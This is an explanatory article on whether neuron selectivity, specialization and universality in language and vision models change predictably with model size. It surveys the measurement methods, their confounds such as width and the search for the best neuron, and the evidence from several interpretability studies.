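# Do neuron selectivity and specialization change predictably with model scale?

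## What are neuron selectivity and specialization, and what would predictable change mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which are tuned on data during training. When researchers build networks of one kind in a range of sizes, the loss (a measure of prediction error) falls along a smooth curve as the number of parameters grows. These curves, known as scaling laws, describe a network's overall performance. Researchers have more recently asked whether neurons, the smallest working parts inside a network, also change in a regular way with size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied this question in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion, and concluded that at least one part of the neuron population follows a scaling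 law. The strength of that conclusion depends on how one defines a neuron, a selective neuron and a prediction.

### The neuron as a unit

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture of today's language models and of many vision models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in a text, small patches in an image) and keeps for each token a vector h, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the model's running state. Researchers call it the residual stream, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers treat each token by itself, and they account for about two thirds of a language model's parameters, by the estimate of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. An MLP layer begins by computing

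m = φ(W_in h + b)

where W_in is a matrix of learned weights, b a vector of learned offsets, and φ a simple nonlinear function that the layer applies to each number separately. In GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that researchers often use for this work, φ is a function named GeLU, which passes large positive values almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. A neuron is one coordinate of m, and its value on a given token is its activation. The neuron's row of W_in works as a template: the better h matches it, the higher the activation.

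The layer then adds W_out m + b_out to the residual stream, where W_out is a second learned matrix and b_out a second set of offsets. Each neuron has one column of W_out, which is a fixed direction, and it adds that direction multiplied by its activation. A neuron with zero activation therefore adds nothing to the residual stream. One can describe a neuron by its input (what activates it) or by its output (how it affects the prediction), and the two descriptions need not agree. Gurnee and Nanda's team counted about 12,000 neurons in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and about 524,000 in the one with 6.9 billion.

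### Why look at single neurons at all

The habit of asking what a single unit responds to comes from neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording for hours from one cell in a cat's visual cortex when they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell went off "like a machine gun", in a phrase of Hubel's that *The life of the cortical column* quotes. Such cells, as *Wider Than the Sky* relates, respond to lines at specific angles. Much later, recordings from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes turned up a neuron that fired to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places, a case that *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes. Two papers of 2017 then made single units a serious subject in artificial networks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to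 Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews and found one unit, out of 4,096, that tracked whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Holding the unit at a positive or a negative value made the network write reviews of the corresponding kind. (The network was a recurrent one, so its "sentiment neuron" is a memory cell and not an MLP neuron in the sense above.)

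In the other paper, *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored every unit of several image networks against visual concepts, such as lamps, that people had outlined in pictures. For each unit, they kept only the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how much those regions overlapped with the outlines of each concept. They also randomly rotated a layer of 256 units, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old units. The next layer can undo such a rotation exactly, so the network loses no accuracy. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched some coordinate fell by 80%. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, the rotation should have made no difference.

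*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why individual coordinates might matter. Because φ acts on each coordinate separately, the coordinate directions differ from all others, and training has some tendency to align meaningful properties with them. The paper calls this a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, which is why the question concerns m rather than h. Even with a privileged basis, the paper reports that properties often fail to align with the coordinates.

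### Selectivity, specialization and universality

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "JavaScript code" or "striped texture". Three questions about a neuron and its features are easy to confuse.

Selectivity is how strongly a neuron's response is confined to one feature or a small set of inputs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron that activates approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. This neuron is about as selective as neurons get, even though commas appear in nearly every kind of text.

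Specialization is how narrow or rare a neuron's subject matter is. For example, one neuron in the seventh layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model activates on the keyword "return" only when the surrounding code is in Go, although many programming languages have that keyword. The 2023 paper labels this neuron 1B.L6.N3108, counting layers from zero. When Gurnee, Nanda and their co-authors fixed context neurons like this one at zero, the model's predictions got clearly worse within the relevant context and stayed almost the same elsewhere.

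A neuron is universal if it recurs in other models. For 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet, GPT-2 has a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter alone and less strongly on tokens that begin with it. The activations of each of these neurons closely track those of some neuron in each of four other copies of the model, trained from different random starting values. Whether a neuron recurs depends on how the models differ, and a new random start is about the mildest difference there is. Dravid and Bahri's team set a harder condition. They compare models from different families, with different training data and designs, and count a neuron as shared when it and a neuron in the other model are each other's nearest match. They call these shared neurons Rosetta neurons.

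A neuron can have some of these properties without the others. The comma neuron is selective and recurs in other models but has no special subject. Conversely, Dravid and colleagues examined a neuron that activates on JavaScript, a fairly narrow subject, and found that it also fires on general web-programming syntax and related languages. Universality is a relation between networks, so studying one network cannot establish it. Researchers found that shared neurons tend to be selective, which does not follow from the definitions. A report that neurons "specialize" with scale therefore does not establish whether they have become any more selective, or any more alike from one model to the next.

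### Several meanings in one neuron

A neuron that responds to one coherent feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The neuron 70M.L1.N111, in the smallest Pythia model, fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a huge variety of other word combinations with nothing evident in common. But in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations are on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have thought the neuron specialized in German.

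The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can assign features to these directions, but when one feature is active, the others then seem slightly active too, which Elhage and Hume's group call interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them are then seldom active together. The group's smallest demonstration has five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features are nearly always present, the trained network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network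 stores four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

It is harder to show that real language models do the same, but the 2023 probing study has a persuasive example. Three neurons in one layer all respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to many other things. Those other things differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. Because a model can represent a phrase well without any single neuron being selective for it, the number of selective neurons does not measure how many things a network can distinguish.

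### The grain of description

All of this assumes that we can say what counts as a single feature. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which is selective if the categories are mammals and everything else, but polysemantic if the categories are species. Nothing about the neuron determines which categories are right. The same problem arises with neurons in the brain. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, so it is unclear whether the neuron represented a person or the television series. Similarly, a Pythia neuron for French text also fires on French names in text that is not French, which led Gurnee and colleagues to ask what counts as "French".

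This difficulty can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model, they suggest, could have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python programs and for shouting in online posts. Someone who tests both models with the single label "all capitals" will find a close match in the small model but only partial matches in the large one. That person may then report that selectivity has fallen, when the larger model's neurons actually respond to narrower categories. Measures that don't use labels avoid this problem but have others.

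Redefining features doesn't avoid the problem either. Elhage's group considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. It is a more serious problem for questions of scale, because the definition assumes that features get their own neurons once networks are large enough, which is close to what a study of neurons and size has to find out. It seems safer to treat every statement about selectivity as relative to a stated set of inputs and a stated level of detail.

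### Power laws

A power law is a relation y = c·x^α, where c is a constant and α is the exponent. In an invented example, the number of neurons of some kind is y = 10·x^0.5, where x is the total number of neurons. A network with 40,000 neurons then has 2,000 of that kind, one with 160,000 has 4,000, and one with 640,000 has 8,000. Each quadrupling of the network doubles the count, but the share falls from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%. The count rises and the share falls in this way for any exponent between 0 and 1, which is called sublinear growth. With an exponent of exactly 1, the share would stay constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c + α·log x, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope α when both axes are logarithmic.

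The scaling law for loss has one more term:

L = L∞ + A·x^(−α)

Here x can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. L∞ is a floor that no increase in x removes, and only the excess above it follows a power law. If α were 0.1, again an invented value, each tenfold increase in x would cut the remaining excess by about a fifth.

### What "predictable" can mean

A claim that neurons change predictably with scale can meet any of three increasingly strict standards.

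The weakest form of predictable change is a consistent direction, meaning that the quantity always rises or always falls as models grow. Even this is not guaranteed. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons at each of several model sizes and reports lower monosemanticity in the larger models, whereas Dravid and his colleagues report that Rosetta neurons become more selective with size while the rest do not. These results can both hold, since Rosetta neurons are a minority and a random sample consists mostly of other neurons. A claim that neurons become more selective with scale therefore has to specify which neurons it covers.

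A stable functional form is a stronger claim, because one equation with about the same exponent must describe model families that different groups trained on different data. A good fit within a single family is weak support. An equation with two free constants will pass close to three or four steadily rising points whatever process produced them, and over a short range a power law is hard to tell from, for instance, a logarithmic curve. Agreement between families is more informative, and so are exceptions. Dravid's team found that the number of Rosetta neurons does not even rise steadily with size in DINOv3, a family of vision models whose training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers. The regularity may therefore depend on a model's training as well as its size.

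The strictest standard is a successful forecast. Researchers fit the curve to some of the models, write down what it implies for models left out of the fit (ideally larger ones), and then measure those. Even when a curve fits well, its predictions for other models can be vague. Across the families that Dravid and his colleagues compared, the exponents for Rosetta neurons run from about 0.5 to 0.7. For a network with ten times as many neurons, an exponent of 0.5 implies 3.2 times as many Rosetta neurons, and an exponent of 0.7 implies 5.0 times as many. Without an exponent measured for the family in question, a forecast could be off by more than half and still agree with the published range. Such forecasts can only describe populations of neurons, such as their number, their share of the network, or their average selectivity. They can't predict what happens to an individual neuron such as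 1B.L6.N3108, because it has no designated successor in a larger Pythia model.

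## How can neurons be compared between models of different sizes?

To predict how a population of neurons changes with model size, researchers need a score for each neuron that means the same thing in a model with 100 million parameters as in one with 10 billion. The existing scoring methods often give conflicting results for the same neuron, and some scores change with model size for reasons unrelated to what the neurons respond to.

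### Scoring neurons against known categories

The class selectivity index suits image networks whose test images carry class labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the images of each class (a unit in such a network is usually a filter that scans the whole image), take the highest of these averages, μ_max, and the average over all other classes, μ_rest, and compute

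selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates it. A unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, a limitation noted in the paper. The index also does not show whether a unit matters. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was −0.43.

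High scores can also be misleading, because the index compares averages. In a hypothetical example, a network sorts images into 1,000 classes of 720 images each. One unit has an activation of 10 on 10% of the shark images and 1% of all other images, and zero on the rest. Its average activation is 1 for shark images and 0.1 for the others, so the index is 0.82. But the unit doesn't activate on 90% of the shark images, and only 72 of the roughly 7,300 images that activate it show a shark.

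*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of failure in a real network. Gale and her co-authors ran 721,536 images through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compared several measures on the same units. The units that looked most selective missed many images of their own class, fired on many images of other classes, or both. One of the measures was precision, the share of the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. But the average class here has about 720 images, so a unit can have perfect precision even if it responds strongly to only 8% of its class. The paper recommends measures from signal detection, such as informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the threshold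 where the difference is largest. The shark unit would score 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

Two measures with the same name may not be comparable. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines a "class selectivity index", but computes it from the labels of only the images that activate a neuron most.

Sparse probing starts from a feature rather than a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues label text by whether it has a feature, such as being in French, and train a classifier to predict the label from only k neurons. When k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron, and its performance on new text shows how well the best single neuron detects the feature. The method can only test features that someone has thought to label. The score also depends on what the text without the feature contains. A neuron that responds to both French and chemical formulas would score perfectly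 if the test compared French only with English novels.

### Explanations and judges

Explanation scoring does not need labels. In the version that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, a language model receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

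A low explanation score may mean that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, that it responds to one thing that is hard to put into words, or that the explaining model is not capable enough. This ambiguity complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, because if neurons in larger models respond to subtler things, their explanation scores could fall while their selectivity rises.

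A simpler method is to show a person or a model the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether they have one thing in common. Dravid and colleagues do this for vision models. They rank 50,000 images by the neuron's average activation across the image and show GPT-5.4 the top 20, each with a map of where the neuron fires. GPT-5.4 then judges, yes or no, whether a single visual feature explains all 20. The prompt is lenient, since even a texture or pattern with no obvious name counts as one feature.

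They also tested how well GPT-5.4 could pick out new images that activate the neurons it judges. After showing it a neuron's top 20 images, they gave it ten new ones in random order and without maps. Five were the neuron's next-strongest images, and five came from the weaker half of the ranking. Over five samples of 100 neurons, its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its precision was 0.87 and its recall 0.70, so on average it found 3.5 of the five activating images and wrongly picked about 0.6 of the other five.

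This is decent evidence that GPT-5.4 recognises what drives a neuron's strongest responses, but weaker evidence that its verdicts on polysemanticity are right. A judge that noticed a neuron fires on both clocks and oranges could do well on the test whether or not it had called the neuron polysemantic. The negative images were also easy, because none came from the upper half of the ranking, where a neuron's moderate responses would probably be. All 500 neurons came from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest model in its series, so the test could not check whether GPT-5.4 recognises features better in larger models. If it does, its verdicts will show a trend with model size that the neurons do not have.

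The verdicts also depend on how many images GPT-5.4 sees. Dravid's team tried between 2 and 50 images, and the share of neurons judged monosemantic fell as the number rose. This is unsurprising, because it is easier to find something in common between two images than among fifty. The share began to level off at around 20 images, and the gap between Rosetta neurons and the rest stayed about the same throughout. The percentages therefore mean little by themselves, but a difference between two groups of neurons can still be informative.

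### Scoring a neuron by its output weights

For language models, the same team uses a measure that needs no text at all, which they took from the work of Gurnee and colleagues on GPT-2. At its last step, a language model compares the residual stream with one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more probable it makes that token. One can therefore take a neuron's column of W_out and compute its cosine with every token's vector (1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). This gives around 50,000 numbers x for each neuron, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score is

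excess kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴ − 3

The fourth power weights outliers heavily, so the score is high when a few tokens have cosines far from the rest. A normal distribution scores zero.

One high-scoring GPT-2 neuron raises the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and has little effect on most other tokens. Another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The skew of the cosines (whether the long tail is positive or negative) distinguishes promotion from suppression, which kurtosis cannot do.

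Some neurons with a clear role score low. One in GPT-2 boosts tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that do not, which splits the tokens into two large groups with no outliers. Another has a smaller direct effect on the token scores than any other neuron in its model. It makes the prediction less certain by acting on the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream. The measure also covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Neurons in early layers can affect the output through later layers, and in GPT-2 and Pythia, neurons with a focused effect on the vocabulary become common only after about halfway through the layers.

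### The best of a larger pool

Searching a model for its best neuron favours large models because they have more neurons to choose from. For example, if every neuron were pure noise and there were 200 labelled examples, the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with the labels would still reach a correlation of about 0.27 in the smallest Pythia model, which has roughly 12,000 neurons, and about 0.33 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 524,000. This calculation treats neurons as independent, which overstates the effect somewhat. More examples shrink the difference, but examples are scarcest for rare features, which are the interesting ones for specialization. A simple remedy is to choose the neuron on one half of the data and score it on the other.

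Chance matches also complicate comparisons between layers. Researchers who compare two networks often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for M pairs of layers in unrelated networks, chance can lift the highest score above the average by an amount that grows with √(log M). When they built unrelated artificial networks from random numbers, with between 2 and 128 layers, the highest score rose with the number of layers. Correcting each pair for chance before taking the maximum did not remove this effect. Correcting for it requires running the whole procedure, including taking the maximum, on scrambled data. Dravid's team similarly repeats its search for mutual nearest neighbours on untrained networks and on scrambled inputs.

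Top examples cover only a small part of a neuron's behaviour. Twenty images out of 50,000 are the top 0.04%, and they can look uniform when the remaining responses are not, as in the Pythia neuron that seemed to be about German. Changes in model size could therefore make neurons look either more or less specialized than they are. If a neuron's main response grows stronger with scale and its weaker ones stay the same, its top 20 images will look more uniform even though it still responds to all the same things. Or a neuron in a large model may respond to a subject so narrow that only 12 of the 50,000 images show it. The other eight images in its top 20 will then be unrelated to the subject, and a judge may wrongly call the neuron polysemantic.

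### Lining up tokens and image patches

Correlating the activations of two neurons requires measuring both at the same places in the input, but different models can split the input into different tokens. One language model might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "un", "happ" and "iness". Their second tokens are different pieces of text, so the activations can't be compared token by token.

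Dravid and colleagues solve this with bytes, the units in which computers store text. They find the byte positions where each model's tokens end and cut the text only at the positions both models share. In the example, the shared boundaries lie after "un" and at the end of the word, so the spans are "un" and "happiness". Within each span, they average a neuron's activations over the tokens. If a neuron in the second model has an activation of 0 on "happ" and 6 on "iness", its value for "happiness" is 3. The averaging reduces the measured activations of neurons that respond to fragments of words, more so when the models share few token boundaries.

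Vision transformers differ in patch size. An image 224 pixels wide yields a 14 by 14 grid with 16-pixel patches and a 16 by 16 grid with 14-pixel patches. Dravid's team discards tokens that don't correspond to a location in the image, then interpolates the coarser activation map to the finer grid. This allows the maps to be correlated, but the coarser model still processed the image in less detail. The problem also affects comparisons within a family, because the smallest OpenCLIP model in the study has 16-pixel patches and all the larger ones have 14-pixel patches.

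The images also change with model size, because the team generates them with the diffusion model (an image generator) that it is comparing with OpenCLIP, and it uses three families of diffusion models to cover the range of sizes. Part of any trend in GPT-5.4's verdicts could therefore come from the images. The effect may be modest, because when the team compared real with generated images for one pair of small models, the two sets of Rosetta neurons had an overlap of about 0.8. But that check covered only the matching of neurons, not the verdicts.

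### Differences between model families

Model families also differ in the function φ. The OPT language models use ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. GPT-2 and Pythia use GeLU, which can output slightly negative values. Qwen2.5 multiplies the output of φ by a second weighted sum, so its activations can be strongly negative. The share of neurons with an activation above zero therefore means something different in each family. The class selectivity index is designed for activations of zero or more. If average activations are negative, its denominator can come close to zero and the score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

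Training methods also affect selectivity, and different measures can move in opposite directions. Morcos and colleagues trained networks of the same size with and without batch normalization, a technique that keeps each unit's activations in a standard range during training. Batch normalization substantially lowered class selectivity but raised mutual information, a measure that includes a unit's information about several classes at once. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) deliberately lowers the class selectivity index in networks of one fixed design to test the effect on accuracy.

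Differences in training data are harder to spot. GPT-2's training data contained little program code, so a shortage of neurons for JavaScript in a GPT-2 model may have nothing to do with its size. The Pythia models are much better suited to studying the effect of size because they were all trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens.

### How width alone can raise a score

Gröger and colleagues show that a wider model can score higher on measures of how similar two networks' representations are, even with identical inputs and no search. Such measures are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, which holds that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow, even if one processes images and the other text.

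Linear CKA, a popular measure of this kind, uses the covariance between every dimension of one representation and every dimension of the other. In a finite sample, each covariance differs slightly from zero by chance, and wider networks have more of these errors to add up. The score for two unrelated networks of width d is therefore on the order of d/n for a sample of n inputs, when it should be zero. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity largely avoids this problem. It finds the k inputs closest to a given input in one network and measures what fraction are also among the k closest in the other. The fraction expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

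Gröger's team corrects for chance by shuffling, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and recomputing the score many times. They take the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed and rescale the real score s, for measures with a maximum of 1, as

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was therefore a by-product of size, but the convergence in nearest neighbours was not.

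These measures describe whole layers, but width can also inflate the kurtosis of a single neuron. The following calculation comes from none of the papers. Suppose that a neuron's output weights have a cosine of 0.3 with 10 of 50,000 tokens, and that the other token vectors point in random directions. In d dimensions, the cosines of random directions are close to normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The aligned tokens make up a share p = 0.0002 of the vocabulary, so the mean of all the cosines is practically zero, and

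variance ≈ 1/d + p × 0.3²

mean fourth power ≈ 3/d² + p × 0.3⁴

The excess kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. The table gives the results for widths of 768 and 5,120, the residual stream widths of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B.

| Width d | Variance | Mean fourth power | Excess kurtosis | Tokens with cosine above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.00132 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.9 | 10 |
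| 5,120 | 0.000213 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁶ | about 35 | 10 |

The score rises about fortyfold, although the neuron's alignment with its ten tokens is exactly the same. It rises because a typical random cosine is 0.036 in the narrow model and 0.014 in the wide one, so a cosine of 0.3 stands out more. The neuron in the wide model does affect unrelated tokens less, and is more selective in that sense. But every direction in a wider space has the same advantage, so the rise would not be evidence that training had made the neuron purer.

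Counting the tokens above a fixed cosine avoids the effect if the cutoff is well above the background. At a cutoff of 0.2, the count is 10 in both models. At 0.1, the count would also include about 140 random tokens in the narrow model and almost none in the wide one. To compare neurons across layers and models, Gurnee and colleagues instead ranked each neuron within its own layer. Ranking removes any distortion that affects the whole layer equally, but it also removes any real change that does so, so it cannot show whether neurons in general become more selective.

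This problem can exist even if a null baseline has an excess kurtosis near zero in models of every size. Width magnifies only the alignment that is already there, so the excess kurtosis of a vector of random weights, or of a neuron with no preference among tokens, stays near zero at either width.

The assumption of random directions is crude, because real token vectors form clusters and so behave as if they had fewer than d dimensions. A neuron's best cosines also may not stay at 0.3 as models widen. Until someone measures the size of the effect in the models being compared, a rise in average kurtosis with model size is weak evidence of rising selectivity.

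### A checklist for a sound comparison

- Compare models from one family, with the same activation function, the same tokenizer or patch size, and the same mixture and amount of training data. Other families are useful as independent repetitions, and should not supply extra points on the same curve.
- Give every model the same inputs, with enough of them to cover rare subjects, and keep the number of top examples constant.
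- Run null baselines at every size, and put them through the entire procedure, including any search for the best neuron or layer. For measures such as kurtosis, add an artificial neuron with a known alignment, to see whether its score changes with width.
- Report whole distributions as well as means, preferably layer by layer. Under the same assumptions as above, a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 with a single token has an excess kurtosis of about 290 at a width of 5,120. One such neuron in a hundred raises the average by about 3, even if the other 99 have not changed.
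- Use more than one measure, and choose measures with different weaknesses. Hit rates depend on labels but not on the width of the residual stream, and for vocabulary cosines it is the other way round, so a trend that appears in both is hard to put down to either flaw.

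## Does the typical neuron become more selective in larger models?

A larger language model is more likely to have one neuron that picks out a given feature, such as a programming language, but this does not make its neurons more selective in general. When researchers scored neurons without first searching for the best ones, selectivity fell with size, stayed about level or changed irregularly. Several of the scores also have flaws that could make selectivity appear to fall when it doesn't.

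### The best neuron for each feature

Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular features. They tested more than 100 features in ten collections, including the language of a text, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. In each layer, they trained a series of classifiers that used progressively fewer neurons, from 256 down to one. They scored the classifiers on new text with F1, which combines precision (the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases it finds) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. If a classifier using one neuron scores almost as well as one using 256, the model represents the feature sparsely.

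Averaged across all the features, representations became sparser as the models grew, but individual features changed in different ways. Facts about people and some kinds of context had one reliable neuron only in models above a certain size. Parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" were represented in much the same way at every size. Some of the simplest features of plain text were represented most sparsely in the smallest models. One possible cause is neuron splitting, in which several narrower neurons replace a general one, as in the earlier example of words in capital letters. Other features had good neurons at some sizes and not others, with no evident pattern.

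The team suggests that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss. On this account, even the smallest model learns parts of speech, but only larger models dedicate a neuron to occupations.

The search gives larger models a small advantage because the reported score is the highest across all layers on the test text, and the largest model has 32 layers while the smallest has six. A substantial advantage should also have raised the part-of-speech scores, but those barely changed.

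A high F1 also doesn't guarantee that a neuron is monosemantic. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its raw activation count. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they hardly affected the score.

The study's main limitation for this question is that its single-neuron scores depend on roughly one neuron per feature, which is a little over a hundred neurons in each model, out of about 524,000 in the largest. The study is good evidence that larger models more often have a dedicated neuron for a feature on the list, but it doesn't show what most of their neurons do.

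### Explaining ordinary neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) did look at neurons in general. It used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and also applied its explanation scoring to models of different sizes. Bau Lab's research summary, *Automated Interpretability*, reports that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. OpenAI's announcement of the paper also says that the technique "works poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain".

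If that guess about later layers is right, part of the decline could come from depth alone. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48. If scores fall from each layer to the next, the deeper model will have a lower average even if neurons in a given layer, such as the tenth, are equally easy to explain in both models.

The low scores could also reflect the weakness of the explaining model, since stronger explainers obtained higher scores. But one of the team's experiments suggests that this is only part of the reason. In layer 10, single neurons had an average score of 0.147, while directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that the team found by searching for easily explained ones averaged 0.718. The layer therefore contained properties that the method could describe, but they mostly did not align with single neurons. The size of the gap is exaggerated because the search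 favoured directions with high scores. The experiment also did not test whether neurons in larger models align less well with such properties, which one would need to know to interpret the decline in scores with size.

Newer tools would make it much cheaper to find out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes Delphi, a scoring system that costs about 150 times less than the original method. Delphi uses openly available models and tests whether a model can use an explanation to detect which passages activate the unit. However, the studies the paper reviews apply such scoring to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The scores therefore describe those directions and not the neurons.

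### A test with people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people to work out what individual units respond to in nine image models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). For the main comparison, they drew 84 units at random from each model. To judge a unit, a participant saw nine of the images that activate it most and nine of those that activate it least. The participant then saw two more images, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. Thirty people judged each unit, and more than 1,900 people took part.

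When the reference images were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy varied little between models, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. They did about as well on a network trained on 400 million examples as on one of the same design trained on a million. In another version of the test, the reference images were synthetic pictures optimised to activate the unit. People did worse with these than with photographs for every model, and somewhat worse still for models that classify images more accurately.

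The 80% applies only to the extremes of a unit's response. For two of the models, performance fell sharply when the test used images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the strongest ones, and it was close to chance with synthetic reference images. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not always well understood in the harder ones. Both models were versions of ResNet-50, so the harder tests could not reveal a trend with size.

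The experiment is persuasive evidence that a decade of progress in image recognition did not by itself make units easier to understand. It is weaker evidence about size, because the largest model in the study has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models also differ in design, which could have cancelled out a modest benefit of size.

Cost limits how far anyone can extend this method. The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automated measures that agree with human judgments. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several such measures, including one for how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and one for whether the images show several distinct things. Its user studies tested how well these measures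 match human perception.

### The case that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) went further and proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Its main evidence comes from fixing a French neuron at zero and measuring the model's loss on French text. Gurnee's team had already done this and found that the loss rose by 8% in the smallest Pythia model and by only 0.2% in the largest. Wang's group repeated the test at three sizes and also found that the loss rose less in larger models. They took this as a hint that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons.

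The experiment does not show that the large model's French neuron is less selective. Between the smallest and largest models, the damage fell by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons rose by a factor of about 43. The French neuron therefore matters about as much in both models, relative to an average neuron's share of the network. Neither paper makes this comparison. A large model may also have several neurons for French, with the others compensating when one is missing.

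Wang's group wanted to detect monosemantic neurons during training, without labelled text. They score each activation z by

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation and S² is its variance. A high φ means that the activation is far from the neuron's usual value. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron is quiet most of the time and stands out when its one feature appears.

Subtracting a constant to suppress such a neuron can make it stand out even more. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 1 and an activation of 7 on pictures of cats. If we subtract 6 before passing the value on, the rest of the network receives 1. But the network was relying on the higher value, so training pushes the neuron from 7 towards 8. Wang's group instead pass on 8 − z, where z is the neuron's activation and the 8 is held constant. The rest of the network still receives 1, but training can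 now raise that value only by lowering z.

The benefits were small. For the language model BERT, the average score on a set of standard tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 with tuned settings. About two fifths of the larger gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Three sizes of an image classifier improved by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Even a large gain would have shown only that suppressing neurons with high φ can improve a model, not whether larger models have fewer of them.

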